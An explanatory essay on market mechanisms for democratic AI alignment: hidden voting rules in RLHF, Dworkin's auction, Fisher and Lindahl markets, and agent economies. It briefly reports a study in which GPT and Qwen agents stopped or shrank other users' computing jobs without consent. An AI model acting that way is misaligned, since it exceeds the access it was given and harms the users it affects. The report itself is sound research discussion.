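# Market-based mechanisms for democratic AI alignment: how they could aggregate public preferences and what limits them

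## Why anyone would use a market to decide how an AI behaves

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with what people want or value, but people want different things. One user might want a chatbot to answer a question about a drug dose with a plain number, while another would rather it sent everyone to a pharmacist. A company that serves both with the same model has to settle the disagreement somehow. Some researchers propose doing this with markets, auctions or priced votes, in which people spend a limited budget on the behaviour they care about most.

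Each of these schemes is a mechanism, which is a rule that takes people's reports, bids or votes and returns an outcome, sometimes with payments. Its purpose is preference aggregation, or turning many people's differing preferences into one collective decision. Developers already aggregate preferences without a market, and the case for a market starts from how they do it.

### How preferences get into a model

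A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. At that stage it will reproduce whatever was in the collection, including things nobody wants repeated, so developers train it further. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, human raters compare several answers to the same prompt. Second, if more than one rater judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements. Third, the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that scores any answer by how well it matches the raters' preferences. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

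Coyne finds that laboratories differ on whose judgement the raters represent, and often don't state it. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote of an early RLHF model that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened out many applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

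Developers now train models partly on written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document on how Claude should behave and why. During training Claude critiques and revises its own answers using these principles, as Fortune (2026) explained, and Anthropic also has it rank possible answers, as raters do in RLHF. This shifts the choice of whose view counts from the raters to whoever writes the document. Anthropic's researchers put together their 2022 constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way", according to a passage quoted in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). Some developers do ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI then changed some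 of the rules that respondents disagreed with, though its staff still approve the final text.

Even a very clever model may not be able to work all this out alone. As OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts it, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

### The vote hidden in the training data

Pooling raters' answers is a vote, though it looks like a neutral, technical step. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when a developer fits one reward model to comparisons from many people, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

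*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a small example in which five people compare three colours. Two of them rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. If a colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. A model trained on these comparisons leans towards red, although three of the five people put blue first.

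Red is not obviously the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. But somebody should have chosen the rule that favours red, whereas in RLHF it comes by default with the standard training formula. The choice of rule matters a good deal. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 ballots over three options on which three respectable voting rules produce three different winners.

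The theorem also assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn evenly at random. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that, for a close relative of RLHF, the match with Borda need not hold exactly if developers oversample long or controversial answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a further result that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if each comparison has a single rater. So the voting rule implicit in a model can depend on how the rating work was organised, which seems a poor way to choose a voting rule.

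An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives some idea of the practical effect. They used a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and then tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful reply in 3.7% of cases. The one trained on the pooled data preferred it in 25.1%. (The harmlessness model was no better than a coin toss at judging ordinary helpfulness, so using it alone was no solution either.)

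### What a majority leaves out

The same paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and are slightly annoyed by mentions of the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to stop mentioning it.

Suppose five students vote on whether to drop the grant. Four are well-off and would each gain 1 point if it were dropped. The fifth could not afford college without it and would lose 20 points. The vote is four to one for dropping the grant, which leaves the group 16 points worse off, because the ballots record which option each student prefers but not how strongly.

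More data of the same kind does not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited pooled comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which option has the highest average value to people. The pooled ranking is correct if disagreement looks like the same kind of random noise for every option. The Pell Grant case does not meet that condition, because one group has far more at stake on one particular option.

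In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Utility here is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. Let β measure how reliably people pick the answer they like better. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. For RLHF, distortion is at least roughly β, and it can grow exponentially in β if the developer also keeps the model close to its starting point, as developers typically do. These theorems cover worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

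Counting strength of preference also has a danger, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, a system that caters to whoever feels most strongly may end up serving fanatics.

### One assistant each, or one rule for everybody

Some of these disagreements don't need a vote. Economists call something a private good when each person can have their own amount of it, like bread. The tone and length of a chatbot's answers are close to private goods. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalizing wherever possible, because averaging serves people badly when they regularly differ from the majority.

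Some decisions about an AI's behavior can differ for each user, but a shared decision has one outcome that everyone must live with. OpenAI's Model Spec contains both kinds. Users can change its defaults, such as style, but its hard rules, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb, apply to everyone. Other systems make shared decisions by their nature. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tests its methods on people's preferences about who should receive a donated kidney. Each kidney can go to only one patient, so the system can't give every patient first priority.

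People care about what an AI tells others, and the Stanford chapter calls such preferences "nosy". Examples are not wanting a stranger to get bomb-making instructions and wanting other people's children to get honest answers. The more of these preferences one thinks should count, the less can be left to personalisation and the more needs a shared rule. This makes a large difference to market design because everyone gets the same shared rule, whoever pays for it, whereas buyers of bread can each choose how much to buy at the going price.

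### Two theorems about voting

The natural response to a bad hidden vote is to look for a better voting rule, but two famous theorems limit the options.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, even with only three people and three options. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

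Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem reaches far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out what he wanted from a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It copes with any rankings people might have.
- It always yields a proper ordering and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
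- The group's verdict on two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five. The Borda count, for one, fails the fourth.

Arrow allowed only rankings as input. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for information about how strongly people held their preferences. His result may not carry over to AI training, because RLHF works with continuous scores and probabilities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* concedes that the formal conditions do not transfer directly, but keeps the weaker conclusion that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values.

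The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from 1973–75, is about honesty. A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Take any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, with at least three options that could each win. If the rule is strategyproof, it simply gives one fixed person their favourite. The five people and their colours show the problem: if two of the three who like blue best pretend to like red least, red drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6. (Raters in RLHF have the same temptation.)

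This theorem also rests on assumptions, and relaxing each one offers a way around its result. First, it covers only rules that involve no randomness. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking one person at random and following that person's wishes is strategyproof, though not very appealing. Second, it assumes that people might rank the options in any order. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer their own ideal point, choosing the median ideal point is strategyproof. Third, it leaves out payments. Market designers use payments because a voter who must pay for influence has a reason not to exaggerate.

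### Three ways to score the result

Comparing mechanisms requires a measure of how good an outcome is, and three measures recur in this literature. The sum of utilities adds up everyone's benefit. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together or, equivalently, takes their geometric mean. The welfare of the worst-off is the utility of the person who benefits least.

Suppose three users must share one rule about medical questions, with these made-up utilities:

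| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answers | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Guarded answers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6.0 | 6 |

The sum and a majority vote both favour frank answers, while Nash welfare and the worst-off measure favour guarded ones. If Chloe's utility under frank answers were 3 instead of 1, the Nash welfare of frank answers would rise to 6.7, enough for that measure to favour them, but the worst-off measure would still favour guarded answers. In this sense, Nash welfare is a compromise between total benefit and fairness.

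Nash welfare also partly addresses Arrow's worry, because its ranking doesn't depend on the scale each person uses. If Chloe in the table used a scale ten times larger, her numbers would be 10 and 60. Her preferences would be the same, but the sum and the worst-off measure would both reverse their rankings of the two rules. The Nash welfare ranking would stay the same, because the change multiplies both rules' scores by ten. It does still depend on where each person's zero lies, so it doesn't fully resolve the worry.

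### The case for prices

When a survey asks people how strongly they feel, they can mark every issue as vital. A fixed budget prevents this. Someone who spends 80 of 100 credits on one rule has 20 left for everything else, so the spending shows what that person would give up. It still doesn't show whether one person feels more strongly than another. Designers who set equal budgets skip that comparison and choose to give everyone the same total say.

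Budgets also let people give way on one issue to gain on another. For example, two users, Dev and Ella, might disagree about two rules. Winning on the first rule is worth 90 to Dev and 10 to Ella, and winning on the second is worth 10 to Dev and 90 to Ella. Voting on each rule separately produces two ties, and breaking each tie with a coin toss gives each user 50 on average. If they spend credits instead, each can buy the rule they care about more, and each gets 90. This result assumes that the value of winning on one rule doesn't depend on the outcome of the other. According to the Stanford chapter, that assumption often fails for AI, since a very helpful answer may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

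The oldest argument comes from Hayek (1945), who wrote in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner can gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances, including the "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Prices make gathering this knowledge unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users worldwide cut back without knowing whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for it. In the same way, if a rule against political opinions had a high price, a user with a mild objection would learn that others care a great deal and that the credits would do more good elsewhere.

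It is unclear how far Hayek's argument applies to AI. He was writing about economies, and he had no theorem or experiment to support the argument. It concerned goods that each buyer can use a little less of, which isn't possible with a rule that binds everyone. Prices in real money also reflect both wealth and need, so many designs use artificial currency, credits with no value outside the mechanism.

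One proposal gives every user an equal budget, which AI agents spend on their behalf in what economists call a Fisher market. Another, meant for shared decisions, sets each person a different price for the same outcome so that everyone chooses it. Quadratic voting lets people cast extra votes on an issue, at a total cost equal to the square of the number cast. In paid auctions, stakeholders bid to move a model's answers toward what they prefer. Other designs reward traders for predicting people's judgments, but leave the judging to people. Some writers favor competition between AI providers for users or public rewards. Critics reject pricing altogether and would have people debate their values, for example in citizen panels.

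## Equal budgets, spent by AI agents on their users' behalf

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that only a market can show what an equal share of resources would be, provided everyone enters it with the same purchasing power. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since applied his argument to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), proposing that every user's agent get the same budget.

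### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to fairly divide the plentiful resources of an uninhabited island. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes how an auctioneer hands each survivor the same number of tokens, sorts everything on the island into lots and proposes a price for each. The survivors name the lots they would buy. If two people want the same lot, or nobody wants it, the auctioneer adjusts the prices and asks again. The auction ends when every lot has exactly one buyer.

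For Dworkin, a fair division has to pass the envy test, which means that nobody would swap their own bundle for anyone else's, even if some people still feel envious. He took the idea from the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, as the *Editors' Note* to an essay by Varian points out.

*Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes two ways to divide an island that are simpler than an auction. Everyone could get the same amount of the same things, but this would suit hardly anyone because people have different tastes. Or everyone could get whatever would leave them equally satisfied, but then people with expensive tastes would get far more than people with modest ones. In the auction, the price of something depends on how much other people want it, so a tiny apartment in Manhattan can be a share equal to a large ranch in Wyoming.

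Dworkin wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains both terms. Shares are ambition-sensitive if they can differ because of people's choices, such as saving instead of spending. They are endowment-sensitive if people end up with less because of something they never chose, such as being born poor or disabled.

Equal tokens achieve only part of this. A survivor who was born blind needs more than the others to live equally well, and cannot insure against something that has already happened. Dworkin proposed using taxes to pay such a person the amount of insurance that the average person would have bought if everyone had faced the same known risk of blindness. The Pomona notes object that it is odd to treat the result as anyone's choice when nobody chose this policy, and that the average policy might pay too little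 to live on. *Equality of resources, risk, and the ideal market* argues that Dworkin's whole account rests on a model of markets that assumes certainty, and that such a model supports a generous safety net instead of insurance.

The same gap would appear among AI users, because equal credits remove the effect of wealth but not of need. If a blind user has to spend 40 of 100 credits on image descriptions, only 60 are left for everything else, while a sighted user still has 100.

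### The same auction as a Fisher market

Economists have a more exact version of the auction, called a Fisher market. Buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods in fixed supply and have no other use for the money. The market is in equilibrium when everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and supply meets demand. If all budgets are equal, economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

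Suppose a service has 10 units of computing time and 10 priority slots (places at the front of the queue) to divide between two users with 100 credits each. User A values a unit of computing time at 3 and a slot at 1, while User B values a unit of computing time at 1 and a slot at 2.

The auctioneer might start by charging 5 credits for a unit of computing and 15 for a slot. At those prices, computing is the better buy for both users. Each would want 20 units, but there are only 10, and neither would want a slot. So the auctioneer raises the price of computing and lowers the price of slots. At 10 credits each, A spends everything on computing and B spends everything on slots, and nothing is left over. A values its own bundle at 30, and B values its own at 20. Each would value the other's bundle at only 10, so neither envies the other.

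The absence of envy is a theorem that holds for any number of users. Everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each user could have bought anybody else's bundle and preferred not to. A second theorem rules out waste, meaning that no other division would make one user better off without making another worse off. Passing the envy test does not guarantee this. If each user got 5 units and 5 slots, nobody could envy anyone because the bundles would be identical, but A's bundle would be worth 20 instead of 30 and B's 15 instead of 20. Dworkin also thought the envy test was too weak by itself, so he added the auction.

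Users gain less from trade when they want the same thing. Suppose B values computing at 2 and a slot at 1, so that both users prefer computing. The price of computing is then about 13.3 credits and the price of a slot about 6.7. A buys 7.5 units of computing, worth 22.5 to A. B buys the other 2.5 units and all 10 slots, worth 15 to B. B would have got the same value from an even split, so all the gain from trade goes to A.

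A planner who wanted the highest total would give A all the computing and B all the slots. This would raise the total from 37.5 to 40 but reduce B's value from 15 to 10. The equal-budget equilibrium instead gives the highest possible Nash welfare, as it always does when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, which is the case here.

These results assume divisible goods. If there is one slot and both users would give their whole budget for it, no price works, because both want it at 100 credits or less and neither can pay more than 100. The economist Eric Budish proved in 2011 that a near-equilibrium always exists if the budgets are slightly unequal and a few items can go unassigned. Calculating the prices is quick when the values of items add up, but can be very hard when they don't, for example when a second unit is worth less than the first.

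This equilibrium may also not capture what Dworkin meant. *Reformulating Equality of Resources* argues that economists have misread him, largely because he was imprecise, and that the envy test needs a clearer account of which preferences it uses. This matters for AI because many preferences about it are "nosy". Someone could be content with their own bundle and still object to what a neighbour's agent does with its share.

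### What Google DeepMind's researchers propose

According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an assistant that serves one person can simply do what that person wants, but it will soon compete with other people's assistants for the same things. The paper suggests that the agents settle such conflicts in an auction modelled on Dworkin's.

AI agents bid in an auction for shared resources they need, such as computing power, access to private datasets, high-priority slots for running tasks, and specialised tools. Each user starts with the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent can spend on bids if the user has given permission. A bid should reflect how much the user wants the item, so the agent needs good information about the user's preferences, and a large bid might need the user's approval. The bids and the available supply determine prices.

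An agent can also earn credits by conceding some of its user's preferences. In the paper's example, two users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One cares most about being near the beach, the other about public transport. Their agents have this information, along with each user's other requests. One agent makes a concession, and the other gives it credits in return. The first agent can then spend those credits on a request that matters more to its user.

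This differs from a Fisher market, where leftover credits are worthless. Tomašev and colleagues count unspent currency as part of each user's bundle when they apply the envy test. They also expect the system to hand out fresh credits from time to time. If two users start with 100 credits each and one's agent pays the other's 20, they enter the next auction with 80 and 120, so their purchasing power is no longer equal. Dworkin would probably not have minded, since the difference comes from what each user chose earlier. A bigger worry is that the no-envy theorem holds only at market-clearing prices, and agents that bargain in pairs might settle on quite different prices.

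Equal budgets also depend on users being unable to buy more credits. Tomašev and colleagues see a separate currency mainly as a way to make a crash among fast-trading agents less likely to spread to the ordinary economy. But they think it may be possible to exchange the currency for ordinary money, under regulation. If that exchange were open to everyone, rich users could buy more credits, and budgets would no longer be equal.

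The researchers acknowledge that the auction counts only the preferences of people who take part, so it leaves out anyone who has no AI agent or doesn't want one bidding for them. They say something else would have to account for those people, but don't work out what. This seems a serious gap in a proposal about fairness, because the people without agents are likely to include many who are already badly off. The researchers also warn that more capable agents may bid better with the same budget, and that ideas of fairness differ between cultures.

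All of this is a design proposal. Tomašev and colleagues did not prove a theorem about their auction or run it, though they point to early proof-of-concept studies in which auctions with self-contained credits worked well, as long as the agents could look ahead and judge what they would later lose by making a concession. The design can settle whose job runs first, but not shared decisions such as what a model refuses to do.

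### Agents as a cure for short attention

Few people would want to bid on computing time all day. Bidding in a combinatorial auction takes even more effort, because people bid on packages of items, and 20 items make over a million possible packages. ForkLog reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, believes quadratic voting, combinatorial auctions and similar ideas sound great in theory but have been held back by the limits of human attention, and that language models remove those limits.

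In early 2026 Buterin proposed giving a personal AI agent to each member of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online group whose members vote on how to run a shared project. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity* summarises the proposal. A DAO may have to make thousands of legal, technical and financial decisions, far more than its members have time to study. Many members hand their votes to a representative, which leaves a few representatives with most of the power. Buterin's proposed agent would learn a member's views from what they had written or said, vote accordingly, and ask the member when it was unsure. He rejects putting AI in charge, since a weak system would govern badly and a strong one could centralise power.

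The argument is plausible for auctions too, but it concerns attention rather than equality. DAOs often weight members' votes by the number of tokens they hold, so an agent that votes diligently for a large holder makes that holder more powerful.

A post titled *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that an agent interprets a person's values, whereas a voter expresses them directly. The post promotes a rival voting system, but the objection is reasonable. An agent that has learned from someone's past writing will tend to vote according to their past views, but people sometimes change their minds by working through a hard question. Asking the user in doubtful cases helps only if the agent recognises those cases. Tomašev and colleagues add that people may gradually change their behaviour to fit what an AI system expects of them. The agent's picture of its user would then become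 more accurate, but only because the user had conformed to it.

How much an agent's mistake matters depends on what it is deciding. If it misjudges how badly its user wants a priority slot, the user waits a bit longer and can correct the agent. A mistaken vote on what an AI may say about abortion is worse, because it affects other people and the user may never hear about it.

### Why one agent for everyone did better

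Giving each person an agent also assumes that the agents will deal with one another competently. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using current AI models in four simulated settings where users share something scarce. In one arrangement, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. In the other, a single agent served all the users. The single agent got better results for the group in every setting, for somewhat different reasons each time.

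In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. The budget fell far short of demand, which in one scenario was nearly three times what was available. With Claude Opus 5, teams of agents achieved 30% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. No agent seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most, and every version of a lead agent added to do this beat the leaderless team. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but the runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

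In a related setting, four programmers each wanted a fix included in a software release, but there was too little testing capacity for all the fixes. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. The teams rarely put the most valuable fixes first. The Opus 5 agents did better than the coordinator had once the researchers told them the release manager's priorities.

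The third setting was a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the person who had lost it. Opus 5 teams managed this for 70.5% of patients and the coordinator for 84.3%. Missing information explains only part of the difference. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all of them in 80% of the cases the Opus 5 teams missed. Often an agent had booked the patient for a later day. Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better than those that could. With firmer booking instructions, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's.

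In the last setting, personal assistants arranged a group food order or a trip, and one user had a request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. That user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placing the order did so before the message reached it. When agents were blocked from ordering with unread messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block.

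None of these agents had a budget of its own, and none could buy, sell or charge for a concession. The experiments therefore do not test Dworkin's auction or the DeepMind proposal, but they are evidence against the more general hope that agents acting for different people will find sensible compromises if they can talk.

Individual budgets might have prevented some of the failures. If each researcher's agent had its own share of the computing power, it would have had a reason to run that researcher's most important jobs first and no right to stop anyone else's. Other failures would also occur in a market. An agent that never acts would not bid, and one that orders dinner before reading its messages would probably also buy before reading the offers.

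The scoring matters as well. Paliskara and colleagues gave a team credit for the total value of the jobs it finished, whoever they belonged to. Suppose one researcher's jobs are worth 3 points per unit of computing and another's are worth 1, and there are 100 units. A coordinator can give everything to the first researcher and score 300. Under equal budgets each researcher gets 50 units, and the score is 200. An equal-budget market that worked perfectly would lose this contest, because it would be pursuing a different goal. (If credits kept their value, the second researcher could sell some computing now and buy it back on a busier night, which would narrow the gap.)

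Prices also leave one coordination problem unsolved. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to choose between two resources, A and B, which could together complete eight jobs. In all 24 runs with the model Haiku, all nine agents chose A after learning that it was working again, so only six jobs were completed and B went unused. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed by switching to B. But the agents had identical instructions and could not see each other's choices, so they had no way to decide which of them should switch.

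Charging more for resource A would discourage crowding, but nine identical agents that see the same price may all move to resource B together. At the price that balances demand, they are indifferent between the two resources, so something still has to assign them. Similarly, user B in the second computing example is indifferent between computing and slots at the final prices and has to be steered towards buying exactly 2.5 units. A central program could solve this by collecting everyone's valuations, calculating the prices and assigning each user a bundle. Paliskara and colleagues did not try such an equal-budget market run by a coordinator.

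## Markets for decisions that bind everyone

A Fisher market works because each buyer gets a separate bundle of goods. A rule on what a shared chatbot may say about abortion applies to everyone, so it cannot be divided among buyers, and one side's win is the other side's loss. Garg, Goel and Plaut (2018), in *Markets for Public Decision-making*, studied whether a market can still work in such cases. They had civic decisions in mind and did not discuss AI, but a list of disputed rules for one model has the same structure.

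### Buying a chance of winning

In this model, a group decides several issues at once, each with two options. Everyone gets the same amount of artificial currency, since many people think it wrong to buy political influence with real money, and many countries forbid it. People use this currency to buy a higher probability of winning for the side they prefer. If supporters of frank medical answers buy 70% of the probability on that issue and opponents buy 30%, a random draw with those odds decides it. In the simplest version, which the examples below use, a 70% chance of winning an issue worth 10 to someone is worth 7 to them.

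Tossing a fair coin on every issue would give each person, on average, half of the most they could get. It requires no credits and no information about what anybody wants, so a market that does worse isn't worth running.

### Why one price per issue fails

The obvious design sets a single price for everyone on each issue. People buy probability for the side they favor, and purchases for the same side add up. The price is right when purchases across all sides total exactly 100%.

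Garg and colleagues built an example in which this fails badly. In a chatbot version of it, suppose ten people share a chatbot, and each wants it to avoid a different topic that the other nine want to discuss. Of these ten issues, each person values winning the one where they stand alone at 1.1 and winning any other at 1. Everyone has 100 credits.

The ten issues are alike, so they all have the same price. With 1,000 credits to spend on ten issues, that price is 100. A person can buy their own issue outright and gain 1.1, or buy one of the others and gain 1, so all ten buy their own. The chatbot ends up avoiding all ten topics, although nine of the ten people wanted to discuss each one.

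| How the group decides | Issues each person wins | Value to each person |
|---|---|---|
| One price per issue | Their own | 1.1 |
| A coin toss on each issue | Half of them, on average | 5.05 |
| Majority vote | The other nine | 9 |

With n people and a lone issue worth 1 + ε, majority voting beats this market by a factor of (n − 1)/(1 + ε). That is about 8 here and would be about 900 with a thousand people. Everyone gets the same amount, so the sum of utilities, Nash welfare and the welfare of the worst-off all fall by that factor. This is a theorem, and for any ε above zero the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. (At exactly zero there are many equilibria, some of them good, so a tiny change in what people want can ruin the result.)

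Purchases also help people who did not pay for them. If someone buys probability for discussing a topic, eight others gain as much as the buyer does, but the buyer has no reason to consider their gain. Garg and colleagues proved that, with utilities of this simple kind, the market has exactly the same equilibria as it would if people benefited only from their own purchases.

The failure is milder when people value each extra bit of probability on an issue less than the last, because they then spread their credits across issues. But in examples of the same type with very large groups, the market still does no better than the coin. Garg and colleagues say the examples are easy to adapt to quadratic voting, though they don't work out the adaptation.

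### A price for every disagreement

Their solution is to charge people according to whom they disagree with. Suppose that, on a single rule, Ana and Ben want frank medical answers and Chloe wants guarded ones. The market creates one good for Ana and Chloe and another for Ben and Chloe, each of which works like a permit that the pair has to divide. To get a 60% chance of frank answers, Ana needs 60% of the permit she shares with Chloe. Chloe has two opponents, so to get a 60% chance of guarded answers, she needs 60% of each permit. Ana and Ben agree, so they have no permit to divide.

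A permit is a private good because only its holder gets any use from it, so a Fisher market can sell it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have 100 credits and can spend them only on this issue. Each permit's price settles at 150 credits. Ana and Ben each buy two-thirds of their permit, Chloe buys a third of each of her two permits, and frank answers win with a probability of two-thirds.

Chloe wouldn't buy more of one permit than of the other, because the excess would get her nothing. If she holds a third of each, her opponents buy the remaining two-thirds. So at equilibrium, people on the same side always hold equal amounts, any two opponents' holdings add up to 100%, and one outcome matches what everyone bought. Each person needs to see only the total price of their permits on each issue. A guaranteed win would cost Chloe 300 credits and Ana 150.

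With the ten people and their ten topics, each permit costs about 11 credits. The person who stands alone on a topic needs nine permits to win it, which cost 100 credits, while each opponent needs only one. Everyone can now spend 100 credits either on winning their own topic, which is worth 1.1 to them, or on one permit for each of the other nine, which are worth 9 in total. They choose the other nine, and the group gets the majority outcome without holding a vote.

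The market doesn't always side with the majority. Suppose five students each disagree with the other four on a different issue, which is worth 20 to that student and only 1 to each of the others. A student can buy either their own issue for 100 credits or the other four issues for 25 credits each. Those four are worth only 4 in total, so everyone buys their own issue and gets 20, five times the 4 that majority voting would give them.

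This depends on having several issues. In the Pell Grant example, the grant would be the only thing on sale, so all five students would spend everything on it. The chatbot would mention it with a probability of one in five, whether the student who needed it had 2 points at stake or 2,000. A market in a single rule is a lottery weighted by the number of supporters on each side, because participants have nothing else to give up.

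### Why the result maximises Nash welfare

Fisher markets with equal budgets maximise Nash welfare when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Permits don't satisfy this condition, because one permit is useless without the others for the same issue. But the older theorem covers any market in which doubling everything in a bundle doubles its value (along with some milder conditions), as it does for permits. People get the same utility from the outcome as from the permits that produced it, so the outcome also maximises Nash welfare.

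Nash welfare rises when some people's percentage gains add up to more than other people's percentage losses. In the ten-topic example, everyone has a utility of 9 under the majority outcome. Moving one percentage point of probability towards the person who stands alone on a topic would raise that person's utility by about 0.12%. It would lower the utility of each of the nine others by about 0.11%, or 1% in total, so Nash welfare would fall.

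Prices are useful when the organiser doesn't know everyone's utilities. If the organiser did know them, a computer could find this outcome without prices. Prices also let each person check that they spent their budget as well as they could.

Garg and colleagues show how to find the prices by trial and error, much as Dworkin's auctioneer does. The organiser guesses a price for every permit and adds these guesses up to show each person a price per issue. People then say how much probability they would buy on each issue. Suppose Ana wants an 80% chance of frank answers and Chloe wants a 40% chance of guarded ones. Together they want 120% of a permit, so the organiser raises its price and asks again.

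For several kinds of preferences with diminishing returns, the number of rounds needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For additive preferences, the prices eventually converge, but the proof puts no limit on how long that takes. Garg and colleagues haven't tested the procedure with people. They point to earlier work on participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. A related procedure worked in practice there, but it aimed for the highest total utility rather than the highest Nash welfare.

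### What the repair costs

The number of permits grows quickly with the number of people. If 1,000 people split evenly on an issue, 250,000 pairs disagree, and if a million people do, 250 billion pairs disagree. A developer would probably have to run the market on a sample of users, or treat people with the same views as one large buyer.

Personal prices may also look unfair. In the ten-topic example, one person has to pay 100 credits for something that costs the others 11. Garg and colleagues accept that this may seem to break the principle of one person, one vote. They reply that everyone starts with the same budget and that both sides of any disagreement face the same price for it. This answer seems fair in theory, but it would be hard to explain to the person who has to pay 100 credits.

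The theorems assume that people report honestly and ignore the effect of their own answers on prices. Garg and colleagues assume this because any mechanism for this problem that is both strategyproof and free of waste must let one person decide everything.

A market like this also needs more information than RLHF usually records. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per rater isn't enough to determine which of two answers has the higher Nash welfare, because an indifferent population produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater are enough under some conditions.

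The limit to two options per issue may be the most awkward. The method extends to more options only if each person values one of them and gets nothing from the rest. With three options and 999 people split equally among them, a single issue would need about 37 million goods. And if the choice is between frank answers, guarded answers and no answer, many people will like their second choice nearly as much as their first, but the extended method would count it as worthless to them.

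### Personal prices and the core

Erik Lindahl proposed personal prices for shared goods in 1919. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person faces their own prices, and at those prices everyone chooses the same outcome. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, give the example of a town split evenly between two projects, A and B, where everyone has one token. For A's supporters, a guarantee of A costs 2 tokens and B is free. For B's supporters, the prices are reversed. Each person's token buys a 50% chance of the project they want, and the remaining probability goes to the free one, so both camps choose the same fifty-fifty lottery.

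Gul and Pesendorfer proved that such an equilibrium exists for any finite number of options and is always efficient. Second choices therefore cause no difficulty. But there can be more than one equilibrium. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob divide a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally and Bob is allergic to peanuts, so Ann should get the peanut butter cake. Bob might get all of the chocolate cake, which maximises Nash welfare, or two-thirds of it, or half. Each division is a Lindahl equilibrium and has a respectable theory of fair bargaining behind it, so somebody still has to choose among them.

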